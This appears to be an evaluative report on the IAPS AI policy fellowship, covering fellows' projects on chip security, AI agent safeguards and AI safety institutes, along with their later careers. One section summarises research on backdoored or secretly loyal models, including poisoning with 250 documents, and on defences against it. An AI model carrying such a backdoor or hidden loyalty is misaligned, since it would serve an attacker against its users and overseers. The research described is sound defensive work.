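Tao Burga, a 2024 fellow, worked on tracking chips. He wrote the working paper *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* with Tim Fist and Vivek Chilukuri, and the Center for a New American Security published it that December. The paper starts from two weaknesses in US export controls. Exporters check buyers against an official blacklist, but a smuggler can set up a new shell company in days for a few thousand dollars. In one reported case, a smuggler ordered 2,400 AI chips through a Malaysian company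 and installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors before sending them to China. The controls also restrict many harmless buyers, because officials cannot reliably see who holds a chip after export or what they do with it.

Burga and his co-authors described three mechanisms that might help:

- **Location verification.** A chip exchanges signals with servers in known places. The delay sets an upper limit on its distance from each server, which can be enough to show that it is not in China.
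- **Bandwidth limits.** The chip can communicate at high speed with only a certain number of others, so a buyer cannot combine enough of them to train a frontier model.
- **Offline licensing.** The chip uses up a licence as it works, and slows down or stops when the licence runs out.

They proposed that the government fund research and, as a commercial incentive, exempt chips with agreed security features from new export restrictions. They thought chipmakers could introduce country-level location checks immediately, but that other mechanisms needed more work. Existing commercial versions are not generally designed to resist a well-funded attacker with physical access to the hardware. This is a serious limitation because a government or large company that has bought smuggled chips is that kind of attacker.

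Much of the paper summarizes an earlier report from the same think tank, presumably *Secure, Governable Chips* by Aarne, Fist and Withers. So Burga's project looks like a good example of a fellow joining an existing line of work and developing it for policymakers. IAPS says that the Chip Security Act incorporated its research on location verification, but several of its researchers worked on that subject, and IAPS does not attribute the result to Burga.

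Aarne also co-wrote *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), the report that came out of Dave Banerjee's fellowship. Banerjee was presumably a fellow in 2025, since he is on neither the 2024 nor the 2026 list. *AI Integrity* examines how an attacker could secretly alter an AI model, either sabotaging it by making it less capable or subverting it so that it serves the attacker's interests. The simplest kind of subversion is a political slant, which ordinary testing can usually detect. A backdoor is harder to find because the model misbehaves only when it meets a trigger, such as a particular phrase. A model with a secret loyalty would need no trigger and would look for ways to help the attacker in many situations.

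Backdoors are already practical. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment in which Anthropic researchers needed only 250 malicious documents to plant one in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Banerjee and Aarne judged that models at the time were not capable enough to act on a secret loyalty, but might be soon.

Banerjee and Aarne recommend securing the computers used for training, auditing the training data, testing the model and monitoring it in use, in case the other defences fail. They want the US government to look for gaps by organising attacks on AI companies that agree to take part. Intelligence agency teams would try to break into the companies' systems. Private specialists would try to corrupt a model on separate test equipment, because an attack on a real training run could waste millions of dollars. Banerjee and Aarne are not confident that this would be realistic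 enough, and they do not know how to test an attack on the earliest training data, since later training may remove its effects.

They also want the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write voluntary standards with three levels of protection. The lowest would defend against groups of about ten professionals with up to $1 million, and the highest against state operations with 1,000 people and close to $1 billion. They suggest that the attack exercises could become mandatory by the third year for developers with large federal contracts. Those companies would surely consider this a burden, although the authors conclude that their recommendations would not impose regulatory burdens on industry.

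Another think tank, the Foundation for American Innovation, uses the report's three types of subversion to explain the problem in *Secret Loyalties in Government AI*. This shows that specialists have found the report useful, but not that any agency has adopted its recommendations.

Rida Fayyaz worked on AI agents, systems that can pursue goals with little human instruction. She had managed technical projects at companies including Tesla and Apple, and used her 2024 fellowship to classify safeguards for agents. She then co-wrote a guide to the subject, which IAPS published in April 2025. IAPS's *AI Agent Governance* divides the safeguards into five groups by purpose:

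| Purpose | What the safeguards do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Make an agent follow the intentions of the person or organisation it serves | Tests of an agent's alignment |
| Control | Keep an agent within set limits | A way to shut it down or reverse its actions |
| Visibility | Let people see what an agent does | Agent IDs and activity logs |
| Security and robustness | Protect an agent from outside attack | Access controls |
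| Societal integration | Fit agents into law, politics and the economy | Rules on legal liability |

Researchers had proposed most of these measures, but they had seldom been tested or widely used. The guide's performance figures are now badly out of date. As of December 2024, the best agent completed about 14% of tasks on WebArena, a test of using websites, compared with 78% for people. Agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The classification is less dated because it does not depend on those scores. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) cites the guide. Because the ITU had already commissioned other work from IAPS, this is weaker evidence of a wide readership than a citation from an unconnected organisation.

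Sumaya Nur Adan's project was to advise a new network of AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models. Governments had agreed to create the network at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The project's deadline was the network's first meeting, in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November, about six weeks after Adan's fellowship ended. In *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, published before the meeting, Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) advised the network to choose urgent work that suited the institutes' technical skills and that the institutes could do better together than separately.

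One candidate was agreement on safety frameworks, the documents in which AI companies explain how they will respond as their models become more dangerous. Companies had promised to publish them, but there was little consensus on what they should contain. Another was information sharing. Institutes could safely exchange testing software or lessons about setting up an institute. Sharing test results would prevent duplicated work, but companies might be less willing to let an institute test their models if other governments would see the findings.

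Adan and her co-authors proposed three levels of membership. Countries with established institutes would have full voting rights. Countries with newer efforts could join working groups and use some shared resources, but not vote. Other organisations could contribute to particular projects as observers. This would let the network include selected Chinese researchers or institutions even if the US and its allies refused full membership for China's government. AI companies could only be observers, to reduce the risk that they gained too much influence over the bodies that test their products.

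The International Network of AI Safety Institutes launched on 21 November 2024 with ten members and without China. The same ten had confirmed their attendance before Adan and her co-authors published their proposal, which was about how the network might expand later. The initial membership is therefore a poor measure of the proposal's influence.

### Applied projects

Applied work is harder to assess from outside. In 2026, Yvette Bourcicot worked with The Future Society to support the implementation of state AI safety laws, and brought senior people together to develop verification tools and policy. This could be very useful, because after a state passes such a law, officials and companies still have to work out what counts as compliance. But IAPS does not name the states or the participants, or link to any document from the project. Bourcicot's former Army post probably also helped her recruit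 the participants, so it is difficult to tell how much the fellowship itself contributed.

For his project in 2024, Amin Oueslati led The Future Society's contribution to two working groups on the EU Code of Practice, a code for companies that make general-purpose AI models. One group dealt with identifying and assessing risks, and the other with reducing them. He was still representing the organisation in both groups after the fellowship, which suggests that it valued his work.

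### What happened to the first fellows

The best evidence on careers is IAPS's account of the 2024 group, which covers all twelve fellows, including those without a new job.

| Fellow | Work during the fellowship | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Christian Chung | Federal procurement; monitoring AI treaties | RAND fellowship alongside his doctorate |
| Christopher Covino | Advice on US security policy and standards | Continued at the US cybersecurity agency, with a part-time role at IAPS |
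| Sumaya Nur Adan | Network of AI safety institutes | Continued research at Oxford and a project with IAPS |
| Romeo Dean | Monitoring AI treaties | AI Futures Project, after his master's degree |
| Rida Fayyaz | Safeguards for AI agents | Microsoft's responsible AI work |
| Vinay Hiremath | Auditing the use of AI | GovAI |
| Amin Oueslati | EU Code of Practice | The Future Society, Berlin |
| Ulysse Richard | Measures to build trust between states | Continued at the UN disarmament office and on his master's degree |
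| Jonathan Schmidt | EU Code of Practice | The Future Society, Brussels |
| Tereza Zoumpalova | Consultation before the Paris summit | The Future Society, Paris |
| Jamie Bernardi | Early access to AI for cyber defence | Seeking a role in UK AI policy |
| Tao Burga | On-chip mechanisms | Institute for Progress, New York University and a project with CNAS |

Eight of the twelve fellows had a new position or had arranged one. Three mainly continued what they were already doing, and Bernardi was still looking for a position.

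The Future Society hired all three fellows who did their projects there. IAPS also took on Covino part-time and later hired Banerjee. The fellowship in effect gives a mentor's organisation a three-month trial of a possible employee, paid for by someone else. Applicants who want a job soon afterwards should probably ask whether a prospective mentor's organisation expects to hire.

None of the twelve next steps was a new government job. IAPS says that some alumni have gone into government, but the employers it names are all non-profits and research organisations. They include the Future of Life Institute and the Center for Health Security, which do not appear in the 2024 account, so they probably hired fellows from later rounds. From the published evidence, fellows seem more likely to go on to think tanks than to government.

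Less is known about the later groups. One 2025 fellow, the Georgetown student Raghav Akula, worked on compute governance and US strategy towards China. AI Frontiers lists a February 2026 article by Akula and IAPS's Erich Grunewald about gaps in the export controls on the fast memory that AI systems need. Severin Field, a 2026 fellow, published a blog post on AI researchers' views of self-improving AI and contributed to a forthcoming report on democratic oversight. It is too early to judge most of the 2026 group's careers, since anyone who took a full 12-week extension finished only in mid-November.

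### Does the fellowship work?

Most of what is known about the fellowship's results comes from IAPS, which has an interest in presenting them well. Its account of the first group covers only the first few months after the fellowship. Some of its statements can be checked elsewhere. The Institute for Progress page *Tao Burga* lists him as a Technology Fellow there and mentions his time at IAPS. The main research projects described above also led to public documents.

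It is harder to tell what these people would have done without the fellowship. Before his, Bernardi had co-founded BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses on AI governance, and had been a fellow at GovAI. Chung, the former government analyst, was already a doctoral student at Princeton. Both would have had good prospects without IAPS. Fayyaz and Hiremath are better evidence of an effect, since they moved from engineering into responsible AI and AI governance. But they had presumably decided to change direction before they applied, so the fellowship may only have eased a move they would have made anyway.

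The fellowship probably helped the three people whom The Future Society hired, because they had spent three months showing their work to their future employer, which an ordinary applicant cannot do. The benefit to AI policy as a whole is less certain. If The Future Society would have filled the same posts anyway, the fellowship mainly changed who got them, and the field gains only if these three do better work than the people who would otherwise have been hired. That gain could still be large at a small organisation, where one poor appointment can hold up a whole project.

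The case is weakest for the most senior fellows, who already have contacts and a professional reputation. They may lack knowledge of AI, and a better job title would be a poor measure of whether they gained it. The 29 fellows in the 2025 group finished in November of that year, so IAPS could now report how many still work on AI policy.
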